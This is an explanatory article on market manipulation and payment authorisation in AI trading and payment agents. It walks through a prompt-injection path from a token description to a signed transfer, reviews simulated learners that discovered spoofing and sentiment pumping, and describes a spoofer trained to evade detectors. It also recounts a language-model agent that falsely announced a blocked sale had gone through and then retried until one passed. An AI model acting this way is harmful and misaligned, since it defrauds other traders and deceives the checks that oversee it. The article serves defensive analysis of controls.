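# Market manipulation and transaction authorisation in AI agents that trade and pay

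## Agents that trade and pay, and the abuses at issue

A financial agent is software that uses an AI model to plan and carry out trades or payments without a person approving each one. The model is usually a large language model, which is trained on text and can follow instructions in ordinary language and operate other programs. Once its owner connects it to a brokerage account, a payment card or a cryptocurrency wallet, the agent can spend real money. It can then distort a market price, pay someone its owner never meant to pay, or move money in the patterns that launderers use. Sometimes a criminal directs the agent to do these things, and sometimes an outsider tricks it into doing them. The agent may also do them while trying to make the profit its owner asked for.

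### What counts as a financial agent

*SoK* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of security research on agents that trade and pay, sets four conditions for counting software as such an agent. The software must keep assets or payment credentials over time, plan and execute transactions itself, do so without needing approval for each one, and deal with outside systems such as exchanges, payment networks and other agents. These conditions exclude a chatbot that recommends shares but cannot buy them, an assistant that fills in an order and waits for its user to confirm it, and an ordinary trading bot that follows fixed rules, such as selling if the price drops 5% in a day.

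*Agentic Artificial Intelligence in Finance* (Aldridge, An and colleagues, 2026) draws much the same distinction between bots and agents. A bot executes a predetermined strategy, while an agent changes its strategy as conditions change, under objectives that people set. This difference matters for security because an agent reads news, product pages and messages from strangers, and any of that text can change what it does next. Someone can mislead a fixed-rule bot with a false price but cannot persuade it to change its strategy.

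Gong (2026), in *Agent-to-Agent Finance*, instead defines these agents by their power to create or discharge obligations. By that test, a simple script that controls a wallet may count, but a highly autonomous customer-service bot does not. Gong's test is better for identifying who can lose money, but an agent's exposure to attacks that work through language depends on whether it uses a language model.

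Agents also differ in how closely people watch them. Mao and colleagues distinguish four levels:

- Level 0, advisory: the agent analyses and recommends, and people take every action.
- Level 1, supervised: the agent proposes transactions and carries out types that people have approved in advance, within strict limits. People decide the exceptions.
- Level 2, delegated: the agent carries out a broad range of transactions under a policy, and people review its work from time to time.
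- Level 3, fully autonomous: the agent runs a portfolio or a financial operation. People set the goals and constraints and approve no individual transaction.

The scale measures how much humans check an agent's actions, not how skilled the agent is. A mediocre model at Level 3 can therefore empty an account, even though an excellent one at Level 0 cannot move any money. Mao and colleagues focus on Levels 2 and 3, where they expect risks that supervised systems do not have.

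### An order book and three ways to abuse it

Most exchanges match buyers with sellers through an order book, the list of unfilled buy and sell orders for an asset, sorted by price. A limit order names the worst price its sender will accept, and it waits in the book if nobody meets that price. A market order takes the best prices already waiting there. Suppose the book for a small company's shares looks like this:

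| Side | Price | Shares |
|---|---|---|
| Sell | $10.04 | 500 |
| Sell | $10.03 | 400 |
| Sell | $10.02 | 300 |
| Buy | $10.00 | 300 |
| Buy | $9.99 | 400 |
| Buy | $9.98 | 500 |

Traders often take the midpoint between the best buying and selling prices, here $10.01, as the current price. A market order to buy 500 shares would take all 300 at $10.02 and then 200 at $10.03. The lowest remaining offer would then be $10.03, so the purchase would have pushed the price up. Honest large orders routinely move prices this way. Market manipulation, by contrast, is conduct that gives a false impression of supply, demand or price, or sets an artificial price. The US Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC)'s *Futures Glossary* similarly covers any planned operation that "causes or maintains an artificial price".

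Spoofing means placing orders one intends to cancel, to mislead others about supply or demand. Suppose a spoofer owns 300 shares and could sell them now for $10.00 each. Instead, they enter buy orders for 2,400 shares at $9.98, low enough that nobody is likely to fill them soon. The order book now shows 3,600 shares wanted against 1,200 on offer. Sellers who take this for real demand withdraw their offers at $10.02, and buyers raise their bids to that price. The spoofer sells the 300 shares at $10.02, cancels the buy orders, and makes an extra $6, a small gain that a program can repeat all day.

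False orders would be more conspicuous at $10.00 than at $9.98, but they would also be more likely to be filled. *Learning the Spoofability of Limit Order Books With Interpretable Probabilistic Neural Networks* (Fabre and Challet, 2025) explains this trade-off. A common predictor of the next price move is the imbalance at the best prices, (B − S) / (B + S), where B is the number of shares wanted at the best buying price and S is the number on offer at the best selling price. In the table, B and S are both 300, so the imbalance is zero. An extra 2,400 shares at $10.00 would raise it to 0.8, but any large seller could then fill the false order and leave the spoofer with 2,400 unwanted shares. That risk is much smaller at $9.98. Orders there leave the imbalance at the best prices at zero, so a detector that uses only those prices would miss them, but the buyers' share of the book across all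 three levels, weighted equally, rises from 50% to 75%.

Fabre and Challet trained a neural network on Bitcoin and Ether orders from the exchange Coinbase to predict the price move in the second after each new order. The network used the sizes and timing of recent orders and their distance from the midpoint. Fabre and Challet then calculated whether a spoofer could have expected to gain from each new order, and found that this was true of 31% of large orders. The figure doesn't measure how many traders meant to deceive.

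Intent is hard to establish. *Detecting Multilevel Manipulation from Limit Order Book via Cascaded Contrastive Representation Learning* (2025) lists two visible signs of manipulation, large orders that appear at several price levels within milliseconds and orders near the best price that vanish just before anyone can fill them. But honest traders also cancel orders, for instance when news arrives. The CFTC's guidance on the American statute (2013) therefore treats good-faith cancellations as lawful and requires, for a violation, that the trader intended to cancel the order before execution.

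In a wash trade, the same party is both buyer and seller. For example, a trader with two accounts offers 100 shares at $10.01 from one and buys them with the other. The exchange reports a trade of 100 shares at $10.01, but the trader's total holdings and exposure are unchanged. This can barely move the price in this order book, because $10.01 is the only price between the best bid and the best offer. It can move the price more in thinly traded assets, where the gap can be wider. If the best bid were $10.00 and the best offer $11.00, the trader could use the same two accounts to create a trade at $10.90, and doing so fifty times would make an inactive market look active.

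A self-match, an account's order trading against its own resting order, can also happen by accident. *Wash Trades*, guidance from the Chicago derivatives exchange operator CME Group, describes independent traders at one firm whose orders meet by coincidence in the firm's account. The exchange's rule defines a wash trade as one made without any intent to take a genuine market position or to expose the trade to market risk (CME Group, 2020). A firm that runs several agents on one account can expect such coincidences and will need records of which agent sent each order.

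A pump and dump needs no false orders. The schemer buys 1,000 shares at around $10 and spreads a false story, perhaps of a takeover. Readers send in market orders for 1,200 shares, which clear every offer in the table. The next offer is the schemer's own at $10.50, and further buyers take all 1,000 shares at that price. When the story is discredited, bids fall back towards $10, and the schemer has made about $500 at the late buyers' expense. Only the information was false, so an agent that trades on news can be a victim as easily as a person can.

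Prices can also depart from the competitive level even when no one is deceived. In tacit collusion, rivals keep their profits above the competitive level without any agreement, because each has found that undercutting the others is unprofitable.

### How a payment gets its authority

Authorisation is the account holder's consent to a transaction, together with the technical proof of that consent. In a payment, the provider first identifies the payer by a password, a card or a cryptographic key. The payer then consents to an amount and a recipient, and a signature or equivalent code ties that consent to the particular payment. Finally, settlement moves the money. On a blockchain, a ledger that many computers keep in common, the payer's private key produces the signature. Anyone can check the signature, but forging it without the key is infeasible.

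An agent changes the second step because its owner consents in advance and in general terms ("keep my software subscriptions paid"), and the agent fills in the amounts and recipients later. Two safeguards narrow the gap between this general consent and the individual payments. A spending policy limits what the agent may pay, with caps per payment or per day and lists of permitted recipients. A mandate is a signed digital record of what the user has authorised the agent to buy or pay, so that others can compare the purchase with the instruction.

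Gong gives the example of an agent that monitors a bank's collateral, notices that one asset has become volatile, and tries to buy a faster price feed. It gets a quote, checks that the seller is on the approved list and the fee is under its cap, pays, and attaches the receipt to its risk report. Gong thinks an ordinary private key suits this badly, because whoever holds the key controls everything in the wallet, and would instead give the agent a narrower authority that its owner can revoke. Even then, somebody could deceive the agent into making a payment within its permissions, which Gong calls being "authorised but manipulated". Whether the law counts that payment as authorised is a separate question, and the answer can decide who bears the loss.

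How much an agent's mistaken payment costs also depends on whether anyone can undo it, so a mistake does much more lasting damage with a crypto wallet than with a credit card. Card network rules let the cardholder's bank recover money from the merchant's bank, often months later, through a chargeback. After a bank transfer, the sender's bank can ask for the money back, but success usually depends on the recipient agreeing or the money still being in the account, although some countries make banks reimburse certain victims of fraud. A public blockchain has no operator with the power to reverse a confirmed payment. The recipient can return it, and the companies behind some stablecoins (tokens pegged to a currency such as the dollar) can freeze their tokens at an address, but a thief can avoid the freeze by quickly swapping the tokens for another asset.

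Money laundering disguises the source of money that criminals already control. UNODC's *Money-laundering* (2018), a teaching module from the UN Office on Drugs and Crime, describes three stages. Placement brings the proceeds of crime into the financial system. Layering moves them through a series of transactions, often across borders, to make them hard to trace. Integration returns them to the criminal as apparently legitimate income, such as a restaurant's takings. The stages can be combined or repeated. In one UNODC example, recruits known as money mules deposit drug cash in small amounts and then transfer it to a shell company as payment for services, which combines placement and layering. Structuring is the splitting of a sum into smaller transfers to avoid a reporting threshold, such as the $10,000 above which US businesses that handle money must report cash transactions. (The UNODC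 module uses the word more loosely, for layering in general.) Software that can make hundreds of small transfers is well suited to both layering and structuring.

### From planted text to a signed payment

Prompt injection is text planted in what an AI model reads so that the model follows it as an instruction. It works because a language model receives its owner's instructions and the material it is working on as one stream of text and cannot reliably tell them apart. Mao and colleagues describe three routes into a financial agent: news and market feeds, the names and descriptions people attach to blockchain tokens and transactions, and messages from other agents. Planted text can also enter an agent's stored memory and influence the agent weeks later. Researchers usually report the attack success rate, which is the share of test attacks that produce the forbidden action.

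Mao and colleagues sort the threats to financial agents into five dimensions. Agent integrity concerns whether someone has corrupted the agent's reasoning through prompt injection, tampered training data or a compromised tool. Transaction authorisation covers keys, spending limits and whether the payment sent matches the one the agent decided on. Trust between agents covers false identities, dishonest negotiation and infection. An experiment they cite showed that planted text can instruct each agent to pass it on to the next. They include "herding" under market manipulation, meaning that many agents built on similar models react together to one false signal. Regulatory compliance covers money-laundering controls, audit records and who is liable.

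Their main claim is that in the worst attacks, a fault in one layer of the system causes harm in another, often bypassing defences that are working as designed. For example, an owner might give an agent a crypto wallet holding $1,000 and ask it to research new tokens and buy promising ones.

1. An attacker issues a token and writes, in its description field, text aimed at AI models.
2. The agent fetches the description as part of its research, and the text enters the model's input alongside the owner's request.
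3. The model follows the planted text and plans a transfer to the attacker's address.
4. It passes the transfer to the wallet software, which accepts requests from this agent and signs with the private key.
5. The network checks the signature, finds it valid and settles the payment.

The wallet and the network have both worked correctly, and the signature does not record why the agent asked for it. A filter on incoming text might have stopped the attack at the second step, but filters can also block real news, such as a headline about a "crash", an example given by Mao and colleagues. They consider the most robust single defence to be a check between the third and fourth steps that compares each proposed transaction with a policy before execution, although this adds some delay. A list of permitted recipients would have blocked this transfer, while a cap of $200 would only have reduced the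 amount.

The survey names this path Prompt-to-Transaction and describes eleven more. The last column gives the standing that Mao and colleagues assign to each.

| Path | How the harm travels | Standing |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt-to-Transaction | Planted text leads to a signed payment | Immediate risk |
| Tool-to-Reasoning | False data from a tool spoils a decision | Immediate risk |
| Tool-to-Transaction | A tool alters the payment after a sound decision | Immediate risk |
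| Supply-to-Integrity | A backdoored plug-in changes transactions | Immediate risk |
| Prompt-to-Key | Planted text gets past the protection around the signing key | Not ranked |
| Agent-to-Market | A counterparty exploits the model's biases in negotiation | Not ranked |
| Identity-to-Market | Fake identities earn trust, then manipulate together | Not ranked |
| Oracle-to-Position | Small errors in a price feed build up in a portfolio | Slow, hard to detect |
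| Negotiation-to-Compliance | Split payments stay under a reporting threshold | Slow, hard to detect |
| Collusion-to-Escrow | Dishonest evaluators release money held in escrow | Slow; speculative in one passage |
| Model-to-Authorisation | A backdoor in the model defeats the spending check | Speculative |
| Regulation-to-Integrity | A gap in regulation permits laundering | Speculative |

These distinctions help in choosing a defence. Better protection of the model's reasoning does not prevent Tool-to-Transaction, where the reasoning was sound and the recipient changed afterwards. The remedy is to bind the payment details from decision to signature.

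The evidence behind the twelve paths is uneven. Mao and colleagues searched Google Scholar and Web of Science with 23 phrases and found 1,373 records, or 1,237 without duplicates. They kept 37 and report screening out 1,192, which leaves eight unexplained. They added 105 works by following references backwards and by choosing protocol documents, regulations and industry reports that the databases index poorly. Nearly three-quarters of the corpus therefore came from outside the systematic search. To derive the paths, they listed the layers of an agent system and asked, for each pair, whether a compromise of one could cause harm in the other while bypassing its defences. They kept the paths with direct evidence and generalised others from recurring patterns. Two coders labelled the layers independently and agreed closely, but both had filled in the labels for only 17 of 30 entries. Their agreement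 shows that the labels are usable, but does not measure how often the attacks occur.

The survey is also inconsistent about which paths are speculative. Its description of methods lists Regulation-to-Integrity, Model-to-Authorisation and Collusion-to-Escrow, but its later analysis lists only the first two. The evidence for some of the other paths also looks thin. Prompt-to-Transaction rests partly on a 2023 demonstration by Greshake and colleagues that planted text could take over real applications. The two works listed as direct support for Oracle-to-Position seem from their titles to be about predicting share prices from analysts' reports and analysing company announcements, and neither topic sounds like an attack on a price feed. The paths are best treated as possibilities to investigate.

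### Stopping a transaction and noticing it later

A pre-trade check tests an order before it reaches the market and may reject it. Surveillance inspects orders and trades afterwards for suspicious patterns. In the order book above, a broker that rejects any order over 2,000 shares would stop the spoofer's order for 2,400. Three orders of 800 would pass, and each would look normal, because the cancellation that makes them a spoof has not happened yet. Surveillance covers the whole sequence, but by then the buyers have paid $10.02. It also raises false alarms (alerts on legitimate activity), and a rule that flagged every large cancelled order would raise many of them. Wash trades are easier to catch in advance if the exchange knows that both accounts have the same owner.

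Payments have a similar pair of controls, a spending policy and a fraud monitor, and both can act before a payment leaves. The policy enforces what the owner has allowed, while the monitor estimates whether a payment looks unusual, typically by comparing it with past behaviour. Forty payments of $5 in one night to an approved merchant may satisfy every limit in the policy and still warrant a phone call to check them. Gong would keep the fixed limits as close to the wallet as possible, so that they hold even if the software directing the agent misbehaves, and leave questions of judgement to anomaly thresholds and human review. Mao and colleagues say that a draft Ethereum standard, ERC-8004, enforces such limits, but Gong describes it as a registry of agents' identities and reputations. If Gong's description is right, the limits have to come from the wallet.

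Neither control does much about herding. If a false headline leads a thousand agents to sell the same share in the same minute, each sale may be within its owner's limits and look normal on its own. Mao and colleagues conclude that the remedy has to apply to the whole market, through circuit breakers that halt trading when prices move too far or rules that stop large fleets of agents from running on the same model.

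## Simulated traders that learn to manipulate prices

A trading program can end up spoofing without anyone having planned it, if its designer rewards it only for profit and spoofing happens to pay. Most of the evidence comes from reinforcement learning, a method in which a program learns by trial and error. At each step the program observes the state of its surroundings, chooses an action and receives a reward, which is simply a number. In Q-learning, a common version of the method, the program estimates how much reward will follow if it takes action a in state s:

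Q(s, a) = immediate reward + γ × expected value of the next state

The discount γ gives less weight to later rewards. The program acts almost at random at first, corrects its estimates of Q after each result, and increasingly picks the actions with the highest estimates. The designer sets the reward and the list of actions but not the strategy, which the program learns in training.

### A trader rewarded only for profit

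Martínez-Miranda, McBurney and Howard (2015) analysed manipulation in these terms in *Learning Unfair Trading*. Byrd (2022) later tested, in *Learning Not to Spoof*, whether a learner would find spoofing by itself. Byrd used ABIDES, an open-source simulator with its own exchange and order book. The market held 500 traders who bid at random around a private valuation, 500 who bought below and sold above such a valuation, and ten fast traders who predicted short-term price moves from the order book. Spoofing works on the fast traders because they react to the bids and offers they see.

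The learner's reward was the dollar gain or loss each time it sold its shares, less a small charge for every request it sent to the exchange. It could take six actions:

- buy a fixed quantity at once
- bid for shares slightly below the current price
- sell everything it owned
- cancel its unfilled orders
- cancel them and bid again at an updated price
- do nothing

The simulated trader's only information about the market was a few yes-or-no facts, such as whether it owned shares and whether a sale would meet its profit target.

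To recognise spoofing, Byrd also trained a neural network to distinguish sequences of 20 order messages sent by a hand-written spoofer from those sent by other traders in the same market. The network gives each sequence a score, Θ, between 0 and 1. On roughly 520,000 sequences held back for testing, it raised 36 false alarms and missed one case of spoofing. That is very accurate, but all the spoofing examples came from variants of one hand-written strategy.

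The table gives averages per simulated day. The last two rows are learners that Byrd trained to avoid spoofing.

| Trader | Score Θ | Its profit | Profit of a typical order-book trader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed honest rules | 0.000 | $517 | −$1,654 |
| Fixed spoofing rules | 0.842 | $48,627 | −$158,853 |
| Learner that cannot bid passively or cancel | 0.000 | $405 | −$1,776 |
| Learner with all six actions | 0.755 | $61,764 | −$756,587 |
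| Learner with reduced reward | 0.072 | $19,987 | −$86,130 |
| Learner with adjusted choices | 0.043 | $21,871 | −$83,964 |

The learner with all six actions therefore behaved much like the spoofer, and earned about 150 times as much as the learner that could not cancel orders. It earned even more with smaller false orders, up to $120,997 a day. It also had rare, catastrophic losses, which Byrd thinks occurred when another trader filled its false bids.

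Nobody told the learner to spoof, but Byrd gave it the actions and information it needed to do so. One action refreshes unfilled bids as the price moves, and one of the yes-or-no facts the learner receives is whether the market has moved away from those bids. Byrd had also checked beforehand that fixed rules using the same actions and facts could spoof at a profit. The experiment shows that seeking profit is enough to lead a learner to spoof when it has few options, but not how often a learner would discover spoofing among the thousands of things a real trading system can do.

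*Spoofing Order Books with Learning Algorithms*, by Cartea, Chang and García-Arenas, derives mathematical conditions under which a learning market maker will spoof. A market maker is a trader who continually offers both to buy and to sell. In the model, the more tolerant the market maker is of the risk of holding unsold stock, the more often it learns to spoof. It spoofs to return its holdings to its preferred level and to make both halves of a buy-and-sell pair more likely to be filled.

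### Putting the recogniser into the reward

Byrd tried two ways of discouraging the behaviour. The simpler one shrinks the reward for closing a profitable position:

r′ = r × (1 − Θ)

A sale that makes $1,000 after a sequence scoring 0.9 gives the learner a reward of only $100. The full $1,000 still goes into its account, but the smaller reward removes the incentive to spoof during training.

The alternative changes how the program chooses an action. Before each move, the program adds each possible action in turn to its recent history, gets a score Θ from the recogniser, and multiplies that action's Q by (1 − Θ). It then picks an action at random, with probabilities proportional to e raised to the adjusted Q. Multiplying a negative Q by a fraction brings it closer to zero, so flagging an action that is predicted to lose money makes the program more likely to choose it.

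Both methods cut the score by about nine-tenths and left the learner with roughly a third of its former profit. Byrd concludes that the learner stayed profitable without learning to spoof. The other traders' results make this less clear. If we multiply the averages by the number of traders of each kind, the ten order-book traders together lost about $7 million a day in the unrestricted learner's market, and the learner collected less than 1% of that. Nearly all the rest went to the thousand ordinary traders, whom the order-book traders would normally have exploited. The ten still lost about $768,000 a day when Byrd adjusted the learner's choices, compared with $14,000 when the learner could not cancel orders.

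The way the learner used its unfilled bids was evidently still costing the order-book traders a lot of money. It may have been bidding lawfully and the traders reacted badly, or it may have been spoofing in a form that the recogniser did not detect. Byrd's measure can't distinguish between these explanations, because Byrd used the same recogniser to train the learner and to evaluate the outcome. Byrd acknowledges that the guidance can inhibit only the behaviour that the recogniser detects.

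### A manipulator that adapts to its detector

Manipulation is harder to detect when the manipulator tries to hide it. In *Market Manipulation* (2020), Wang and Wellman trained a neural network to disguise a spoofer's orders as those of a market maker. They trained it to fool a detector while changing the original orders as little as possible, so that the orders would still move the price. They then alternated for three rounds between training a better detector on the disguised orders and training a new disguise to fool that detector.

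Each disguised set of orders was fed back into a simulated market under identical conditions. The control included the spoofer's real purchases and sales but no false orders.

| Orders | Profit | Price distortion kept | Caught by existing detector | Caught after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original spoofing | 411 | 100% | – | 100% |
| First disguise | 362 | 50% | 0.59% | 100% |
| Second disguise | 310 | 30% | 0% | 100% |
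| Third disguise | 303 | 22% | 0% | 100% |
| Same trades, no false orders | 324 | 0% | – | – |

By the second round, the disguised manipulator earned no more than it would have without spoofing. To look like a market maker, it had to place smaller orders on both sides of the book and at riskier prices, and other traders began to fill them. However, each new disguise got past the existing detector almost every time, and the first was still clearly profitable, so a manipulator can make money until the detector is updated. The manipulator also continued to distort prices after spoofing stopped being profitable.

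Kurshan, Balch and Byrd (2025), in *The Agentic Regulator*, interpret the experiment more hopefully and write that evasion forced the manipulator to become an honest market maker. That overstates the result, because the third disguise still produced 22% of the original distortion. They propose running recognisers beside each trading model, across each firm, and at the regulator. The firm's recogniser would pool the orders of all its agents, which could reveal a spoof that several agents carry out together and that looks innocent in each account. Their abstract says that a case study shows such controls containing harmful behaviour in real time, but the case study describes a design and reports no test of it.

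### A trader that also writes posts

Spoofing misleads other traders through orders. *Exploring Sentiment Manipulation by LLM-Enabled Intelligent Trading Agents* (Byrd, 2025) describes a learning trader that could also influence others through social media posts, all of which stayed inside the simulation. About every 30 seconds, the learner chose how many shares to buy or sell and a sentiment score for the stock from −1 to 1. Software converted the score into words such as "extremely negative", and a small Llama 3.2 language model wrote a post expressing that sentiment. About once a minute, a second trader read a sample of posts, classified them as positive, neutral or negative, and traded accordingly.

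The market replayed real Nasdaq orders for eight shares and one index fund over five days. The learner's reward was the percentage change in the value of its portfolio. Byrd ran 180 trials in which the learner could only trade and 180 in which it could also post. Posting raised its average daily profit by 50%, from about $533 to $803, and profit rose for seven of the nine securities. The trader who read the posts lost 14% more.

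No instruction mentioned pumping, and the learner had no information about what its outputs meant. But Byrd had built the control for the mood of its posts and connected it to a simulated trader that treated the posts as true, so the learner only had to find a use for it. Byrd infers from the profits that it did, but does not report whether cheerful posts tended to come before sales, the pattern that would indicate a pump and dump.

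The profits are weak evidence for this. The reader's extra loss is about $2.50 a day, far too little to explain a gain of $270. The rest must have come from the replayed orders or from chance. The standard deviation of profits between trials was above $1,000 for most of the securities. If the trials are treated as independent, the $270 is only about 1.4 standard errors, which could easily be luck. Comparing matching days might be more conclusive, but Byrd gives no significance test. Byrd also measured both figures on the hour of data the learner had trained on. In an earlier check without the second trader, the learner's average profit fell from over $500 on its training hour to about $20 on later data.

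*The Accidental Pump and Dump* (Byrd, 2025), published in the proceedings of a November 2025 conference, is probably a later version of the February paper. The conference record does not link the two, but *Your Agent Says Yes* (Li, Su and colleagues, 2026) cites the conference paper for a reinforcement-learning trader that influences others through a language model, a description that fits the February experiment.

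### Manipulation cycles and the shape of price impact

Whether manipulation is profitable also depends on how strongly orders move prices. *Square-Root Price Impact Is Necessary for Endogenous Manipulation Cycles in Learning-Agent Markets* (Zhou, Chen and Wei, July 2026) studies a simulated market with one large institution and 20,000 small investors who tend to buy after prices rise. A small neural network controlled the institution. An evolutionary algorithm repeatedly varied the network's settings and kept the versions with the highest return over 2,000 trading days.

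The trained institution went through about nine cycles, each lasting about 222 days. It bought heavily for 26 days, pushed the price up by wash trading for 38, sold its shares over 130, and waited 28 for the price to settle. Its average return was 37.7%. It did not need wash trading to make this return. When the researchers removed the effect of wash trading on the price, the return rose slightly, with fewer cycles. The main text gives final return as the only reward, but the supplement mentions a bonus for cycles. An institution retrained without the bonus still went through 6 to 11 cycles.

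Their rule for price impact is:

ΔP / P = λ × sgn(D) × √(|D| / V₀)

Here ΔP / P is the proportional price change, D is net demand in shares, sgn(D) is +1 for net buying and −1 for net selling, V₀ is a normal day's volume, and λ is a constant, set to 0.008. Net buying equal to 1% of daily volume raises the price by 0.08%, and four times as much buying only doubles the effect, to 0.16%. Under a linear rule with the same constant, ΔP / P = λD / V₀, the increases would be 0.008% and 0.032%.

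Zhou and colleagues explain the cycles with simplified equations in which the institution buys more as the price rises, amplifying any small rise. Two forces work against this. The price drifts back towards the share's underlying value, and the institution slows down as it nears its target holding. The square-root curve is steepest at zero, so even small purchases move the price enough to overcome both forces, and the swing grows. The curve flattens as orders get larger, so the swing stops growing and the price settles into a repeating cycle. Under the linear rule, small purchases move the price too little to overcome the two forces, and the swing dies out.

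The title overstates this result. The linear result comes from the simplified equations, and the researchers did not retrain the institution in a linear market. Using the same λ for both rules also makes linear impact ten times weaker than square-root impact at 1% of daily volume, so the comparison changes the strength of the impact as well as its shape. A larger λ would bring the instability back. One passage says that linear impact would make the market of small investors unstable, although the abstract calls that market unconditionally stable. The institution also learned profitable strategies with less capital than a lasting cycle requires, so square-root impact can't be a condition for profitable manipulation in general.

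It is also unclear whom the institution exploits. In the standard setting, its orders are about 140 times as large as the small investors' effective demand, and the cycle continues even with that demand removed. The profit seems to come mostly from the pricing formula, which ensures the institution can always find someone to trade with.

### Requests that look acceptable one at a time

A check on single orders can miss any of these strategies. Li and colleagues (September 2026) measured this problem with ten language-model agents on a virtual exchange where agents could send messages, trade and issue their own tokens. In four of the eight runs, a pre-trade check examined each financial request and allowed it, flagged it but let it proceed, or blocked it. The check, also a language model, could see the agent's own recent messages but not its inbox or other agents' messages.

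The check labelled 2,878 of 5,435 requests as possible misconduct and blocked 503 of them, or 17.5%. It blocked 45.8% of the requests labelled as pump and dump, 11.2% of those labelled as coordinated manipulation, 4% of those labelled as wash trading, and none of the 41 labelled as spoofing. These figures are weak evidence of the check's accuracy, because the same model chose both the label and the verdict.

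One sequence shows how a scheme can continue despite blocked trades. An agent called GoldenWhale issued a token, MOON, kept 35 million of them, and privately asked a promoter, CryptoGuru, to generate interest. CryptoGuru publicly predicted a three- to fivefold rise while privately planning to sell. A retail agent, HappyTrader, bought 1.77 million tokens, citing the prediction. In the third round the check blocked sales by both organisers, but GoldenWhale announced that its sale had gone through. The check blocked four more attempts by GoldenWhale in rounds 49 to 52. In round 53 it only flagged a similar request, and GoldenWhale's holding fell to zero.

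Li and colleagues do not claim that anyone lost money. HappyTrader sold half its tokens in round three and recovered slightly more cash than it had spent. The scheme came from the agents' instructions, which directed GoldenWhale to launch a token, recruit the promoter and plan an exit, and suggested the name MOON. The experiment is therefore useful as evidence about controls. The check kept no record of blocked sales, so the organiser could keep trying. Li and colleagues suggest that a blocked sale should raise suspicion of later requests and of the other agents involved.

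### Whose intent?

The learners in these experiments are hard to fit into manipulation law, much of which depends on what the trader intended. Under CFTC guidance quoted by Byrd, spoofing in US futures markets requires an intent to cancel the order, and recklessness is not enough. To prove manipulation of a futures price, authorities must generally show a specific intent to create an artificial price. CFTC Rule 180.1, a broader rule against manipulative and deceptive schemes, also covers recklessness. In securities law, the SEC describes manipulation as "intentional conduct designed to deceive investors".

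The European Union's Market Abuse Regulation, adopted in 2014, defines manipulation by its effect. An order is manipulative if it gives, or is likely to give, a false or misleading signal about supply, demand or price, or if it secures an artificial price. The regulation expressly covers orders and cancellations by algorithms. The person responsible has a defence if they had legitimate reasons for the order and it followed a market practice the regulator accepts.

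| Rule | State of mind required |
|---|---|
| US spoofing provision | Intent to cancel before execution |
| US futures price manipulation | Specific intent to create an artificial price |
| US Rule 180.1 | Intent or recklessness |
| EU rule on orders and trades | None in the wording |
| EU rule on spreading false information | Knew, or ought to have known, that it was false |

If someone used Byrd's unrestricted learner to trade real futures, the learner could not be a defendant, since neither legal system treats software as a person. Even if a program that reliably cancels its bids after selling could be said to have the functional equivalent of an intention, a court would still need a human or a company to hold liable.

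An owner who asked only for profit and had no idea how the program made it would probably lack the intent that the American spoofing test requires. An owner who has seen a long series of surveillance alerts and leaves the program running is at much greater legal risk, because that looks at least reckless and a court might infer intent. Intent was easier to prove in earlier cases because the software was designed for the purpose. A jury convicted the futures trader Michael Coscia in 2015 after the programmer testified that Coscia wanted software that avoided having its large orders filled. Language-model agents may leave clearer evidence of intent than a table of Q values does. The instructions in the MOON experiment state the purpose of the scheme in plain English, and anyone who wrote them for a real market would have the required intent.

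A developer is harder to hold liable, because selling a general learning system with a "cancel" action is not spoofing, and liability for helping someone else to spoof normally requires knowledge of what they are doing. American prosecutors charged the programmer Jitesh Thakkar over software written for the spoofer Navinder Sarao, but dropped the case in 2019 after the judge threw out one count and the jury could not agree on the others.

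Under the EU regulation, the owner's ignorance matters less. If the learner's bids misled the order-book traders, a regulator could hold the firm that placed them responsible without proving intent. Intent still matters to some extent, because whether a bid misleads depends partly on whether it was genuine, and a learner's bid is neither clearly genuine nor clearly false. It also matters in criminal cases, because the accompanying EU directive requires states to criminalise only serious manipulation committed intentionally. For the trader that writes posts, responsibility would depend on whether its owner ought to have known that the posts were false. In one post, Byrd's model invented a sale of 10,000 shares. Language models are well known to invent facts, so an owner could hardly call this unforeseeable.

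The legal scholar Tom Lin thinks that American law, which is built around people with bad intentions, will struggle with opaque trading systems. According to The Regulatory Review's *AI and the Future of Market Manipulation*, Lin wants the SEC and the Justice Department to seek heavier penalties against financial firms for misconduct involving AI, but to be lenient with firms that tried to prevent it. Penalties would depend on a score, which aggravating factors would raise and a sound compliance programme would lower. Lin also wants regulators to test how firms respond to AI-generated false data, and to encourage small investors to hold diversified funds for the long term, which limits the harm from manipulation of any one share.

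Other scholars object that making policy through enforcement leaves firms unsure of the rules and can punish the same violation unequally. Lin accepts that public guidance should accompany the penalties. For the learners described here, it seems a more serious problem that heavier penalties only apply if there is a violation, and the spoofing provision isn't violated if nobody intended to cancel the orders. Byrd's suggestion that regulators recommend or require that firms run recognisers on their trading agents avoids this problem, because a regulator can check whether a firm ran them without establishing what it intended. This would need good recognisers, though, and Byrd's had been exposed to only one kind of spoofer.

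### From simulators to real markets

None of these experiments took place in a live market, so their dollar figures should not be applied to one. Byrd's spoofing learner had several advantages over a real trader. Its messages reached the exchange in 33 billionths of a second, over 600 times faster than those of the quickest order-book trader. Its victims followed fixed rules and kept relying on the order book while each lost hundreds of thousands of dollars a day. Real firms would change their software or stop trading, which would reduce the spoofer's profits.

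Simulators that replay real orders cannot show how the people who placed them would have reacted to manipulation. *Multi-Agent Market Simulation for Deep Reinforcement Learning with High-Frequency Historical Order Streams* (Byrd, 2025) describes one that replays orders with nanosecond timing alongside simulated traders. The replayed orders arrive exactly as they did on the day, whatever the learner does to the price. Because manipulation works by changing other people's behaviour, its success in the simulator depends on how the researcher programs the traders who do react. Gu et al. (2024) compared spoofing strategies, including a learned one, while varying how closely a simulated market maker spaced its offers, since a thick order book may respond very differently from a thin one to the same false bid.

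The direction of the results is more believable than their size. *AI Trading in Financial Markets* (Goldstein, 2026) also reports simulated learners that manipulate prices for profit and collude with one another. Fabre and Challet's calculations from real Coinbase orders suggest that the opportunity to manipulate prices also exists outside simulators. A learner that can place and cancel orders freely could plausibly find it in a market where others trade on what the order book shows. A firm can test for this before deployment by running its learner against simulated traders that read the book, and comparing its profits with and without the power to cancel. In Byrd's market, the learner made $405 a day without that power and $61,764 with it.

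## Trading algorithms that collude without an agreement

Trading algorithms that learn can also distort a price without sending any false orders. If each one trades a little less aggressively, they all earn more, and prices become less accurate for everyone else. Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, found that simulated traders reach this outcome without exchanging messages or being told to cooperate. The paper calls this collusion, but whether that is the right word depends on why the traders hold back, which cannot be determined from their profits alone.

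### How private information moves a price

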